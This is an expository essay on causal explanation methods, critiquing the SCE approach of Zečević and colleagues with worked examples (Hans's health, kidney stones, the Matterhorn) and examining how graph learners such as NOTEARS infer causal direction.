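To the question "Why is Hans old?" the program answers that there is no causal explanation. The question is valid because Hans's age, 80, is above the mean, but age has no parents in the graph, so the recursion ends at the first call. The answer describes only the graph, and Hans's age may well have causes, such as the year of his birth, that nobody included.

The same reply can come from a graph that a learner estimated badly. If the learner failed to find any cause of mobility, "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" gets "no causal explanation", however much it learned about the other variables. Zečević and colleagues defend such replies by arguing that a model should be able to recognise when there is nothing to know. That defence holds for age in the example, but the reply is worded identically when a cause exists and the learner missed it.

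A value exactly equal to the mean is neither above nor below it, so there is no valid why-question about that value, and the recursion has no instruction for a parent that has it. This will be rare with continuous measurements, but with yes-or-no variables it can affect everyone. If all patients in a data set received a treatment, each patient's value equals the mean, and nobody can ask why Kurt was treated. The natural fix is to end the branch there, as for a variable without parents.

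Sometimes every parent gets an "although", so the answer gives no reason. Zečević and colleagues discuss an example from a kidney stone study, in which stone size influences both the choice of treatment and recovery. If the model omits stone size, the answer can only be that a patient did not recover although he had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a procedure that removes stones through a puncture in the back. They propose adding "because of an unknown reason".

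The linear equation justifies this addition even if nobody suspects a hidden cause. A person's distance from the mean is the sum of the parent variables' contributions and the noise. If every parent's contribution was in the opposite direction to the outcome, the noise must have been in the same direction as the outcome and larger than those contributions combined. By the same reasoning, "no causal explanation for Hans being old" could be reworded as "Hans is old for reasons outside the model".

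But an unknown reason can also make the known ones wrong. Over all patients, 83 per cent recovered after the puncture procedure and 78 per cent after open surgery, so without stone size the procedure appears to help. Among patients with small stones, the figures were 87 and 93 per cent, and among those with large stones, 69 and 73 per cent. Once stone size is in the model, the coefficient for the puncture procedure relative to open surgery is negative, so the sign rule gives "because" instead of "although". Zečević and colleagues keep the "although" in the answer they print for the full model, which contradicts their own figures. With the smaller model, a doctor would learn from the words "unknown reason" that something is missing, but not that the missing variable reverses the stated effect of the treatment.

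## When general effects give the wrong reason for one case

An SCE can give a poor reason for what happened to one person even when every arrow in the causal graph is right and every coefficient is exact. It assesses each parent using only the sign of the parent's effect in the population and the signs of two comparisons to the mean. These three signs leave out much of the information in the model.

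### A small cause beside a large unknown

In the model $Y := 0.1X + U$, $Y$ has one parent, $X$. If an individual's $X$ is one unit below average and their noise term $U$ is fifty units below average, $Y$ is 50.1 units below average. $X$ contributed 0.1 of that, or 0.2 per cent. The program still outputs "because $X$ is low", since the coefficient is positive and $X$ and $Y$ are both low.

The sentence is true, since $X$ did lower $Y$ a little. But someone who acts on it by raising $X$ to the average will gain only a tenth of a unit out of fifty. The program cannot detect this problem because the five numbers in a causal scenario do not include the noise term.

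For weak causes, the verdict is close to a coin toss. Let $X$ and $U$ be independent, normally distributed and equally variable. The correlation $\rho$ between $X$ and $Y$ is then about 0.1, and the share of individuals for whom both lie on the same side of their means is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 53\%$$

So the answer uses "because" for 53 per cent of people and "although" for 47 per cent, even though the cause made almost no difference to most of them. With a correlation of 0.5, the share of "because" answers rises only to 67 per cent.

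Hans's health shows the same problem on a smaller scale. We can see this by rerunning his case with one variable changed, using the standard three-step counterfactual calculation. First, we infer his noise terms from his data. With the coefficients from the simulation, his age and diet predict a health score of −0.2 × 80 + 0.6 × 75 = 29. He scores 35, so his noise term for health is 6, compared with an average of 27.3 for the three people. Second, we replace the equation for the variable we are changing with a constant. Third, we recompute everything downstream, keeping his other noise terms as they were.

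| Change to Hans | His health |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Average food habits | 31.0 |
| Average age, food habits held at 75 | 42.7 |
| Average age, food habits free to respond | 31.1 |
| Average noise term for health | 56.3 |

The last change matters most, and an SCE cannot include it. Zečević and colleagues suggest the phrase "because of an unknown reason" for hidden causes, and it would fit here too. In a linear model, a program could find such cases by subtraction and add the phrase whenever the noise contributed more than any parent.

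In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2008) discuss a television with sound but no picture. The viewer knows of one possible cause, a faulty picture tube, but also knows that the picture sometimes disappears when the tube is fine. In their framework, noise terms cannot serve as explanations, so the missing picture has no complete explanation. If the viewer thinks that a faulty tube would be the real cause nine times out of ten, it is a partial explanation with a "goodness" of 0.9. Naming the unknown influence and adding it to the model creates an explanation where there was none, which Halpern and Pearl compare to the invention of gods and to medical names for clusters of symptoms. Calling the influence "an unknown reason" avoids suggesting that the cause has been discovered.

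### Dividing an extreme value among its sources

Research on outliers looks mainly to the noise terms for causes. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) scores a value by the negative logarithm of the probability of a value at least as extreme. It also defines a conditional score for how unexpected a variable's value is given the values of its parents.

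In the paper's example, $Y = X + N$, where $X$ and the noise $N$ are independent and each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In one case, $X$ is 2 and $N$ is 1, so $Y$ is 3. $Y$ is then 2.1 standard deviations from its mean, while $X$ is 2 from its own, so $Y$ is a slightly stronger outlier than $X$. But noise of 1 or more occurs 16 per cent of the time, so the noise at $Y$ was not very unusual, and most of the surprise in $Y$'s value came from $X$.

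To quantify this, Janzing and colleagues write the outlier as a function of all the noise terms, including that of $X$. They reveal the terms one at a time, record how much the score drops at each step, and average each term's drop over all possible orders. This average is the term's Shapley value. In this example, the method attributes 3.0 of $Y$'s score of 4.1 to $X$ and 1.1 to $N$.

The same formula does less well on the example with the small cause. If $X$ has a standard deviation of 1 and $U$ one of 20, $Y$ has a score of 5.1. The formula assigns 0.9 of this to $X$, or 18 per cent, although $X$ accounts for only 0.2 per cent of the deviation. If $U$ is 50 units below average, $Y$ can be as low as it was only if $X$ is at least one unit below average, which has a probability of 16 per cent. The formula gives $X$ credit for this however small its coefficient, unless it is zero. In a linear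 model, the plain contributions of −0.1 from $X$ and −50 from $U$ are a better guide.

Two later papers modify the method. *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms* (2023) also allows for an abnormal arrow strength in the case being explained. *Score-based Integrated Gradient for Root Cause Explanations of Outliers* (2026) replaces the averaging over orders with an integral along a line from the observed noise values to normal ones.

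Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, ask when the sentence "y is large because x is large" is acceptable. They turn both values into events, "X is at least as large as x" and "Y is at least as large as y", and compute an explanation score:

$$\mathcal{E} = 1 - \frac{\log P(Y \ge y \mid do(X \ge x))}{\log P(Y \ge y)}$$

Here $do(X \ge x)$ means setting $X$ to a random value from the range at or above $x$. A score of 1 means this makes the outcome certain, and 0 means it makes no difference. A score far below one half would be grounds for rejecting the sentence. The score is about 0.7 for the example with $Y = 3$. For the small cause, with the inequalities reversed because the values are low, the score is 0.004, so the "because" would have to be removed.

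The score also shows that each link in a causal chain can be a good explanation even when the chain as a whole is a poor one. In an example from Haghighat and Janzing, a rare event sometimes triggers a second event, which always triggers a third, but the third usually happens for a separate reason. Suppose the first event has a probability of one in a billion and triggers the second 1 per cent of the time, and the separate reason also occurs 1 per cent of the time. The first event explains the second with a score of 0.82, and the second explains the third with a score of 1. Yet the first event only raises the probability of the third from 1 to 2 per cent, which gives a score of 0.15. An SCE would join the two links with "because" without indicating that the first event is a poor explanation of the third.

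Haghighat and Janzing also tested a language model's five-step story of how a man with schizophrenia became homeless. They asked the same model, in separate conversations, how probable each step was. It rated the step from his eviction to his lack of family support at only 5 per cent, and the whole story scored 0.29. They stress that a high score would not have shown that the causal graph was right.

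### Effects without a single sign

In the examples so far, a parent's effect had the same direction for everyone. Now let $Y := XZ$, where $X$ and $Z$ are independent and have mean zero. Raising $X$ by one unit changes $Y$ by $Z$ units, which averages to zero over the population, so the arrow from $X$ to $Y$ has no sign.

Someone with $X = 3$ and $Z = 2$ has $Y = 6$, above the mean of 0. If $X$ had been average, $Y$ would have been 0, so $Y$ is high because $X$ is high. Someone with $X = -3$ and $Z = -2$ also has $Y = 6$, but because $X$ is low. The rules can't express either reason. In practice, the estimated effect will rarely be exactly zero. Sampling error may make it 0.02 or −0.02, and its sign then determines the answer for everyone.

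Zečević and colleagues say that effects in a non-linear model cannot simply be read off as coefficients, but that the rules work with any numerical description of the effect. Their example for a yes-or-no cause is the average effect, which is the mean outcome if everybody has the cause minus the mean outcome if nobody does.

An average effect can also mislead when its sign is clear. Suppose a medicine raises the health of three quarters of patients by 4 points and lowers that of the rest by 8. Its average effect is 3 − 2 = +1 point. A patient from the second group takes the medicine, which makes him worse, and he ends up in poor health. Because the average effect is positive, his treatment is above its mean and his health is below its mean, the program wrongly reports that his health is bad *although* he took the medicine.

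Even a perfect clinical trial may not settle such cases. If half of all patients recover with a drug and half recover without it, the drug may do nothing, or it may cure everyone who would have stayed ill and harm everyone who would have recovered. The SCMs for these two possibilities predict the same data and the same trial results. But for a patient who took the drug and did not recover, the drug made no difference under the first model and prevented recovery under the second. Janzing and colleagues therefore require the functions and noise terms, as well as the graph and the probabilities, when the question concerns a particular event.

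Sometimes describing the cause differently fixes the explanation. If $Y = \sin(X) + N$, then $Y$ rises and falls repeatedly as $X$ increases. Haghighat and Janzing would accept "y is large because sin(x) is large" but not "y is large because x is large". Describing $X$ differently does not help with $Y = XZ$, because whether a high $X$ raises or lowers $Y$ depends on $Z$.

### When the direct and total effects disagree

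The average effect defined above is a total effect, because everything downstream of the cause can change. For linear models, Zečević and colleagues equate the effect with the coefficient, which is the direct effect. In a linear model, these effects are equal for every arrow unless an indirect path also connects the same two variables.

The direct effect of age on health is negative (−0.2) but the total effect is positive (+0.1), so using the total effect would change the explanation of Hans's health from "because of his high age" to "although he is old". According to the table of counterfactuals, Hans would have had a health score of 42.7 instead of 35 if he were of average age and kept his present diet. But at that age he would also have eaten worse, with a food score of 55.7, and his health score would have been only 31.1.

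Both answers are right, but a doctor who hears "because of his high age" can't tell that this answer assumes an unchanged diet. The program also removes the clause that Hans eats well because he is old, which could have helped her notice the assumption.

The total effect of age also depends on the time span, so any statement of it needs to specify one. In the simulation by Rödling and colleagues, each year's value is 0.4 times the result of the equation plus 0.6 times the previous year's value. If health responds to this delayed food score, being one year older lowers health by 0.03 points in the first year and 0.02 in the second. The effect turns positive in the third year, as diet catches up, and then approaches +0.1.

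Patients can't change their age, but where people can act on the answer, confusing the two effects can cost them money. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) shows this with a bank loan. The bank approves an application if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000. Savings consist of an initial deposit plus 30 per cent of income. The bank rejects an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000. With savings held fixed, he would have needed an income of just over 100,000. But a higher income would also have raised his savings, so just over 85,000 would have been enough.

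An applicant who is told only the lower income figure may decide that savings don't matter, spend some of them, and be rejected again. Beckers therefore wants an explanation to state which variables it holds at their actual values and which ones nobody may interfere with. Here the initial deposit stays at 2,500, and savings must still depend on income. The explanation for Hans could be corrected in the same way, to "because of his high age, *given how he eats*".

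Another of Beckers's examples shows that chaining two correct explanations can produce a wrong one. A fire breaks out in an office and sets off the sprinklers, and the building survives. The building survived because the sprinklers came on, and they came on because of the fire, but this does not show that fires protect buildings. On Beckers's definition, the fire is not an actual cause of the survival, because without a fire the building would also have survived, and its survival would not have depended on working sprinklers.

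Beckers proves that these distinctions disappear if none of the inputs causes another. Many methods for advising people on how to change a decision assume this, but it is false for Hans and the loan applicant.

### Two sufficient causes, one of which acted

Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so his rock would have shattered the bottle if hers had not. The example comes from David Lewis, and philosophers call the pattern pre-emption.

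By a simple counterfactual test, Suzy's throw is wrongly ruled out as a cause, because the bottle would still have shattered without it. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) sets out the current version of Halpern and Pearl's solution, which needs variables for the hits as well as the throws. Suzy's rock hits the bottle if she throws, Billy's hits it if he throws and hers has not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits.

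An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions. The event and the outcome must both have happened. Changing the event must prevent the outcome when some set of other variables is held at their *actual* values. And the cause must contain no superfluous parts. Billy's rock did not actually hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw was a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy's throw, because it would require holding fixed that Suzy's rock missed, but her rock hit.

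Suppose the data for an SCE come from many rounds in which each child throws half the time. The first part of the SCE is correct: the bottle shattered because Suzy's rock hit it, although Billy's did not. The full recursion adds that Billy's rock did not hit, although he threw. That puts two "although" links between Billy's throw and the broken bottle. In a linear model, two such links mean that the first cause favoured the outcome. This is wrong here, since Billy's throw changed nothing. If a user hides the variable for Billy's hit, the program merges the two arrows into a single positive one and reports that the bottle shattered *because* Billy threw.

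A model that contains only the throws and the bottle also gives "because" for both children. The model is correct, since the bottle shatters whenever somebody throws, but it omits whose rock arrived first. Halpern and Pearl's definition could not single out Suzy as the cause from this model either.

Signs also don't show whether causes work together or separately. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest. In one version either match is enough to burn the forest down, and in the other both are needed. The graph and signs are the same in both versions, so an SCE names both matches either way. But stopping one arsonist would have saved the forest only in the second version.

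Actual causation also has problems, partly because the definition allows any alternative to what happened, however unlikely. Halpern and Pass imagine Bob in a room with a bomb that a secret 100-digit code would defuse. He runs away and the bomb explodes. The definition counts his running away as a cause of the explosion, since he could have entered the right code instead. Halpern and Pass propose a version in which the answer depends on what Bob would most plausibly have typed.

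Because of the same permissiveness, the definition counts Hans's age and his food score of 75 together as a cause of his below-average health, even though 75 is better than average. Changing only his age or only his diet could not have raised his health to the average of 60, but changing both could have. At age 20 with a food score of 100, his health would have been 62.

Showing that an outcome would not have happened without a cause also does not establish that the cause is important. Haghighat and Janzing consider an outcome that requires both a fairly common condition and a much rarer one. If the common condition has a probability of one in ten and the rare one has a probability of one in ten thousand, the common condition has an explanation score of only 0.2 and the rare one has a score of 0.8, even though the outcome would not have occurred if either condition had been absent. This is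 one reason they prefer probabilities under interventions to counterfactuals about the individual case.

### What the person asking already knows

Halpern and Pearl define an explanation as something that the asker did not know for certain and that would, if true, be a cause of the outcome in every situation the asker still considers possible. Not every cause is therefore an explanation. Someone who already knows that Mr Johansson worked for years in asbestos manufacturing learns nothing from hearing this as the reason for his lung cancer, but may need to learn that asbestos causes lung cancer. Someone who knows that asbestos causes lung cancer but doesn't know where he worked needs to learn about his job.

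An SCE gives both people the same sentence. Hans's doctor has his records and already knows that he is eighty, but she may learn that age lowers health and that poor health reduces mobility. These claims are parts of the causal model, which Halpern and Pearl allow an explanation to include. In their terms, such parts are the main thing an SCE can offer a well-informed reader.

The more exact definitions can take a lot of computation to apply. Eiter and Lukasiewicz (2013), in *Causes and Explanations in the Structural-Model Approach*, report that deciding whether something is a cause or an explanation is intractable in general, and that explanations are harder than causes. They found fast algorithms for special cases, such as tree-shaped graphs in which each variable has few parents and few possible values. By contrast, the SCE program needs to check each arrow only once if it stores its answers.

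### How far partial knowledge goes

The alternatives also need more information than an SCE does. To produce an SCE, a program needs the graph, the signs of the effects, the means and one person's values. To add "mostly", it also needs the sizes of the effects.

| Approach | What else it needs |
|---|---|
| Three-step counterfactual | The full equations, and enough information to infer the person's noise terms |
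| Actual causes (Halpern and Pass) | The same, plus variables that record which cause acted |
| Explanations (Halpern and Pearl) | The situations that the asker considers possible, with probabilities for partial explanations |
| Explanations that guide action (Beckers) | A perfectly known model without randomness, and a list of what to leave alone |
| Splitting an outlier (Janzing and colleagues) | The full equations and the distribution of every noise term |
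| Explanation scores (Haghighat and Janzing) | Probabilities of the events with and without an intervention |

Zečević and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is hard and call their approach pragmatic, because it works with partial, qualitative knowledge of the SCM. Their theorem that any graph learner can supply an SCE requires only some number for each pair of variables. This defence is reasonable, because the full equations are rarely available and a method that required them could often give no answer. A doctor, for example, may be confident that old age is bad for health and good food is good for it, even though nobody knows the distribution of everything else that affects health. The answers are also short enough to read out to a patient.

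The defence is strongest when an expert has drawn the graph by hand and knows only the signs of the effects. It is weaker when a learner has estimated a linear model, because the coefficients are then available and the program discards most of the information in them. An answer that used them could still be short: "Hans's health is 25 points below average. His age accounts for 8 of them, his good diet makes up for 4, and the other 21 come from things outside the model."

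## Explanations from learned causal graphs

The SCE program accepts any causal graph, whether an expert drew it or an algorithm inferred it from data. In October 2021, Zečević and colleagues stated a theorem that algorithms that infer a causal graph from data can generate SCEs. Their examples were the graph learners NOTEARS, CGNN and DAG-GNN and a class of neural causal models. In June 2022, they restated the theorem for any method that induces a graph, including methods not yet invented.

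### What the theorem proves

The proof that every learner can answer why-questions takes two lines. Apart from the data and the question, the recursion needs only a matrix that gives the strength of the arrow for each ordered pair of variables, or zero if there is no arrow. A learner that estimates an SCM supplies these numbers. A learner that estimates only the arrows supplies a matrix of zeros and ones, which Zečević and colleagues treat as a special case.

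This is correct as long as the graph has no cycles, but the proof doesn't require the arrows to be right, so it also applies to a program that draws them at random. *CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for graph learners, uses a similar program as a control. The program, RandomRegress, puts the variables in a random order and fits regressions in that order. If mobility happens to come first and age last, an SCE based on the resulting graph may be that Hans is old because he walks badly, yet by the theorem RandomRegress is as interpretable as any other learner.

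Another proposition in the 2021 paper has the same limit. It states that every graph a method outputs is the graph of at least one SCM. The proof constructs an SCM to fit the graph, so this need not be the SCM that generated the data. The theorem guarantees that the program can compute an answer, but whether the answer is true depends on how good the learner is. *Position* (2026), which treats explainable AI as a causal problem, says more generally that the quality of causal discovery directly affects how faithful the explanations are.

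The matrix is also harder to get from some learners than the proof suggests. NOTEARS estimates a linear SCM, so its coefficients can go straight into the matrix. CGNN fits neural networks to each candidate graph and keeps the graph that best reproduces the data, so it has no coefficients to copy. For such cases, the 2021 paper splits each equation into a noise part and a separate term for each parent, then takes the effect of each term. An equation like $Y := XZ$ cannot be split this way. DAG-GNN contains a matrix, but its entries connect transformed versions of the variables. Their signs are guaranteed to hold for the original variables only if the transformations preserve order. In 2026, Zečević and colleagues developed the static method for linear SCMs, where these difficulties do not arise.

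### Arrows without signs

A more basic defect of a matrix of zeros and ones is that it omits the sign of each effect. The because-rule and the although-rule need that sign, and the program treats every 1 as positive. Zečević and colleagues mention that the mostly-rule no longer applies when all arrows are equally strong, but not that the signs are lost.

Suppose a learner recovers Hans's graph perfectly and returns it in this form. The program then treats age as improving health. Hans is older than average and less healthy, so the answer introduces his age with "although", as it does his food habits. The answer becomes "Hans's mobility is bad because of his bad health, although he is old and eats well", which gives no reason for the bad health. Similarly, the program would describe the Matterhorn as cold although it is high.

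This is easy to fix in a linear model. We can use the learner's original data to regress each variable on its parents, then put the coefficients into the matrix. Evaluations of graph learners rarely check these coefficients, though. Li and colleagues compare a learner's zeros and ones with those of the true graph. A common score, the structural Hamming distance, counts the arrows we would have to add, delete or reverse to turn the estimated graph into the true one. It ignores the signs of the coefficients, so it can be zero even when every sign is wrong.

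### Eight graphs for one data set

Some learners return an equivalence class instead of a single graph. An equivalence class contains all the graphs that imply the same conditional independences, so tests of independence cannot tell them apart. Of the twelve learners that Yi, He and colleagues (2025) tested in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, two, PC and GES, return an equivalence class.

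The only such independence Hans's graph implies is that a person's age and food habits don't help predict their mobility once we know their health. Seven other graphs imply this independence and no others. They connect the same pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of the arrows. The table sorts the eight graphs by the variable that has no parents.

| Variable without parents | Graphs | Why is Hans's mobility bad? | Why is Hans old? |
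|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2 | Health, which depends on age and, in one graph, food habits | No causal explanation |
| Food habits | 2 | Health, which depends on food habits and, in one graph, age | Food habits and, in one graph, health |
| Health | 2 | Health, which has no cause | Health and, in one graph, food habits |
| Mobility | 2 | No causal explanation | Health and, in one graph, food habits |

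No arrow has the same direction in all eight graphs, and in six of them Hans's age has a cause. Even if PC ran without error on unlimited data from this model, its output would not determine which of these answers is correct.

Entering each undecided connection into the matrix in both directions would make health and mobility parents of each other, and the recursion would never stop. A program therefore has to pick one graph from the class or report only what all the graphs in the class have in common, which is very little for Hans.

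Ordinary knowledge rules out all but the two graphs in the first row. Health and diet don't change a person's age in years, so age can have no parents. In both remaining graphs, Hans's age affects his health, and he moves badly because of his health. They differ in whether his diet affects his health or his health affects his diet.

The alternative is to assume more about the equations. Yi and colleagues list four kinds of model in which the data identify a single graph:

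- linear equations with noise that does not follow a normal distribution;
- linear equations with normally distributed noise of the same variance for every variable;
- non-linear equations to which the noise is added;
- the same with a further non-linear transformation of the result.

In an explanation like "Hans's health is bad because of his age", the direction of causation may depend entirely on an assumption about noise that the reader never sees. The data alone cannot confirm that this assumption holds.

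### Nine questions for three learners

Zečević and colleagues tested NOTEARS, CGNN and DAG-GNN on nine why-questions about four data sets. Two contain real data, one on the altitude and temperature of weather stations and the other on kidney stone patients. The other two are synthetic and cover Hans's health and the mileage left in a car's tank. For each question, they printed a reference answer from the true or accepted graph and each learner's answer. They did not tune the learners' settings, and they warn that tuning is probably important for CGNN.

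In the following result, an answer counts as right only if it has the same causes and the same "because", "although" and "mostly" as the reference.

| | Reference gives a cause | Reference gives no cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS | 2 of 6 | 3 of 3 | 5 of 9 |
| CGNN | 2 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 4 of 9 |
| DAG-GNN | 1 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 9 |
| All three | 5 of 18 | 6 of 9 | 11 of 27 |

A program that always replied "no causal explanation" would score 3 of 9, or 9 of 27 over three runs. The learners' combined score was only slightly higher, and DAG-GNN alone did worse than the program. A more lenient marker could give NOTEARS one more point, because its answer correctly named both causes of the low mileage and differed from the reference only by adding "mostly".

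Eight of the thirteen wrong answers to questions that have a cause are "no causal explanation". Most of the others are strange, such as "Hans's mobility is bad because of his good nutrition," which comes from CGNN's graph. DAG-GNN reversed the arrow between altitude and temperature, which produced "The altitude of the Matterhorn is high because of the low temperature." Nine questions are too few to rank the learners, and several share a data set, so a single wrong arrow can make more than one answer wrong.

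The June 2022 paper contains two different answers from NOTEARS about Hans's mobility. In both, his good diet is the main reason for his bad health. In one, his age is a further reason for the bad health, while in the other he moves badly *in spite of* his age, which acts on mobility directly. No single graph could give both answers, so NOTEARS must have produced at least two graphs for this example. The paper does not discuss the discrepancy.

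Zečević and colleagues nevertheless regard the absurd answers as useful, because they reveal what a learner has got wrong. Anyone who reads that the Matterhorn is high because it is cold can identify the reversed arrow without looking at a matrix. They trace the error to the assumption of linear equations and normally distributed noise, under which the data fit equally well whether altitude causes temperature or temperature causes altitude. They report that DAG-GNN can learn either direction depending on the random seed.

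This use of SCEs depends on the reader knowing the subject well enough to spot the learner's mistakes. Everybody knows enough about mountains to do this, but in a data set on cell proteins, an explanation based on a reversed arrow sounds as sensible as the correct one, and only a specialist might notice the error. Missing arrows are even harder to detect, because "no causal explanation" is sometimes the right answer.

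People can misread a generated explanation even when it is absurd. DAG-GNN's answer to "Why is Hans old?" lists his good diet and poor mobility as causes, then adds "which is because of his bad health". Zečević and colleagues take this last clause to refer to his mobility, and credit the learner with finding the correct arrow from health to mobility. But the same learner's answer to "Why is Hans's mobility bad?" is that there is no causal explanation. If both answers come from the same graph, mobility has no parents in that graph, so the arrow from health is not there.

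The wording fits better if Hans's bad health explains his *nutrition*. That agrees with a third answer from DAG-GNN, in which he eats well because of his bad health and mobility. The ban on repeated causes would explain why mobility isn't mentioned the second time. On this reading, all three answers come from the same graph, and the arrow that the authors singled out for praise is an effect of English grammar.

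Another answer suggests that some errors arose after the learning. The reference explanation attributes the low mileage to the owner's bad driving style, but CGNN's explanation attributes the small size of the same owner's car to a good driving style. A wrong graph can make driving style a cause of the wrong thing, but it can't change whether a value is above or below average, which depends only on the data. Unless the two questions concern different drivers, an error occurred in converting the codes into words.

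### How NOTEARS finds its arrows

NOTEARS, which Zheng and colleagues published in 2018, was the main learner in these tests. Earlier methods that score whole graphs searched through them one by one or in small steps, and the number of possible graphs grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables. NOTEARS replaces this search with a smooth optimisation problem that standard numerical methods can solve.

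Let $W$ be the matrix of coefficients for $d$ variables. NOTEARS looks for the $W$ that predicts each variable from its parents with the smallest squared errors, added up over all variables, plus a penalty that keeps the number of arrows small. It does this under the condition

$$h(W) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) - d = 0$$

The symbol $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, so $W \circ W$ contains the squared coefficients, which are never negative. The diagonal of this matrix's $k$-th power adds up the routes of $k$ arrows that return to their starting point. The exponential combines all the powers, and the trace, tr, sums the diagonal. Subtracting $d$ removes the contribution of the zeroth power, the identity matrix. The result is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles.

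For example, with two variables, if the coefficient is $a$ in one direction and $b$ in the other, then $h = 2\cosh(ab) - 2$. This is zero only if $a$ or $b$ is zero, so there can be at most one arrow between the variables. In practice, NOTEARS allows cycles at first and penalises them increasingly heavily. At the end, it deletes all coefficients below a threshold.

The condition rules out cycles but does not determine which way an arrow should point. That comes from the squared errors. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ have correlation $\rho$. A variable without parents contributes its whole variance to the error, and a variable with the other as its parent contributes only the share $1 - \rho^2$ of its variance. The two totals are

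$$X \to Y:\quad \operatorname{Var}(X) + (1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

$$Y \to X:\quad (1-\rho^2)\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Y)$$

The error for $X \to Y$ minus the error for $Y \to X$ is $\rho^2\,(\operatorname{Var}(X) - \operatorname{Var}(Y))$. The error is therefore smaller when the arrow runs from the variable with the lower variance to the one with the higher variance, whatever the true direction.

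Variances depend on units. Suppose the altitudes of weather stations typically differ from their mean by 300 metres and the temperatures by 2 degrees. With altitude in metres, its spread of 300 exceeds 2, so the squared errors favour an arrow from temperature to altitude, and the graph implies that the Matterhorn is high because it is cold. Measuring altitude in kilometres reduces its spread to 0.3, which reverses the arrow and gives the explanation that the Matterhorn is cold because it is high. NOTEARS got this arrow right in the nine-question test, but on this criterion a different choice of units could have reversed it.

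The criterion is reasonable when every noise term has the same variance. An effect then varies more than its cause, because it inherits some of the cause's variation and adds its own, so variance is a reliable guide to direction. The equal-variance model is one of the four kinds in which the data identify the graph, but the noise variances must be equal in the units actually used.

Simulated data often satisfy this condition by accident. Reisach and colleagues (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measured how well the order of the variances matched the causal order, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Common simulations scored above 0.94, while a real data set of protein signals scored only 0.57. NOTEARS performed excellently on the raw simulated data but far worse once every variable had been rescaled to the same variance. A deliberately simple method that sorts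 the variables by variance and then runs regressions could compete with the best learners on the raw data.

Standardising therefore removes the information that NOTEARS used, although it fixes the unit problem of the mostly-rule. With two standardised variables, the squared errors and the penalty are identical in both directions, so incidental details such as the starting values determine which direction NOTEARS chooses. *Better Simulations for Validating Causal Discovery* (2024) argues that a variable's variance should contain no information about the graph, since the scale is arbitrary, and proposes another way to simulate data.

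### How well learners do now

The evaluation by Yi and colleagues found better results for NOTEARS and its relatives than this history would suggest. They ran more than 70,000 experiments on over 2,400 synthetic data sets, each time breaking one of eight assumptions. For example, some data contained measurement errors, or came from non-linear equations when the learner was designed for linear ones. The learners that use smooth optimisation generally held up well, except on rescaled data.

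That result is relevant to the error about Hans. Zečević and colleagues attribute the mistakes of NOTEARS to the health data being non-linear, and a straight line can miss a non-linear effect. If moderate exercise is good for mobility but too little or too much is bad, the best straight line may be almost flat, and the threshold then deletes the arrow. But if such learners usually cope with non-linear data and fail on rescaled data, the scale of the variables is at least as plausible a cause. Rerunning the test with each variable in several units would help to settle this.

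NOTEARS-MLP learns non-linear relationships by replacing the linear equations with small neural networks. Its optimisation easily gets stuck in local optima, and the result depends on the starting values, according to *CauTion* (2026). Users also have to carefully tune the penalty strength and the threshold for deleting arrows. An SCE can gain or lose a clause when a coefficient crosses that threshold, even though nothing about the patient has changed.

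Error rates are high on real data. *Efficient Differentiable Causal Discovery via Reliable Super-Structure Learning* (2026) reports that 57 per cent of the arrows NOTEARS finds in the protein data are correct, and that it finds 21 per cent of the arrows in the reference graph. An improved version that first narrows down the possible connections raises these figures to 67 and 32 per cent. The share of correct arrows is the chance that a cause stated in an SCE is real. If errors were independent, a chain of two causes from plain NOTEARS would be right about a third of the time. Plain NOTEARS also misses about four fifths of the true direct causes, so these would never appear in any answer.

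Many newer learners are pretrained on large collections of artificial SCMs and then estimate a graph for a new data set without fitting a model to it from scratch. The theorem applies to them too, since they output a matrix. Li and colleagues compared classical, neural and pretrained learners on real data and on 1,200 SCMs, of which 1,000 were purely synthetic, 100 represented processes from everyday operations, and 100 came from scientific formulas. No learner was best throughout. Rankings changed considerably between the groups, and success on synthetic SCMs did not reliably carry over to the others.

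A pretrained learner may also score high because it was trained on similar SCMs. Li and colleagues therefore hold back half of their SCMs for later rounds. Someone who wants to explain patient records with such a learner cannot simply choose the one with the highest benchmark score, because the records may not resemble any of the groups in the benchmark.

### Kidney stones and a hidden common cause

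Every learner mentioned so far can fail, even with unlimited data, if a common cause is missing from the data set. According to Yi and colleagues, none of the twelve learners they tested supports hidden common causes. The kidney stone data illustrate how a missing common cause affects an explanation.

Patients with large stones were more likely to have open surgery and less likely to recover. The table shows the recovery rates given earlier, along with the differences between the two treatments.

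| | Puncture procedure | Open surgery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 87% | 93% | −6 |
| Large stones | 69% | 73% | −4 |
| All patients | 83% | 78% | +5 |

The puncture procedure has a lower recovery rate than open surgery for both kinds of stone but a higher rate overall, because a larger share of its patients had small stones. Given the recovery rates for each kind of stone, an overall rate of 83 per cent means that about 78 per cent of the puncture patients had small stones. The overall rate of 78 per cent for open surgery means that only about 25 per cent of its patients did.

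A linear approximation makes the two effects easy to compare. Choosing the puncture procedure instead of open surgery costs about 5 percentage points of recovery, and having a large stone costs about 19. Large stones were 53 percentage points rarer in the puncture group, so the observed difference between the groups is

$$-5 + (-19) \times (-0.53) \approx -5 + 10 = +5$$

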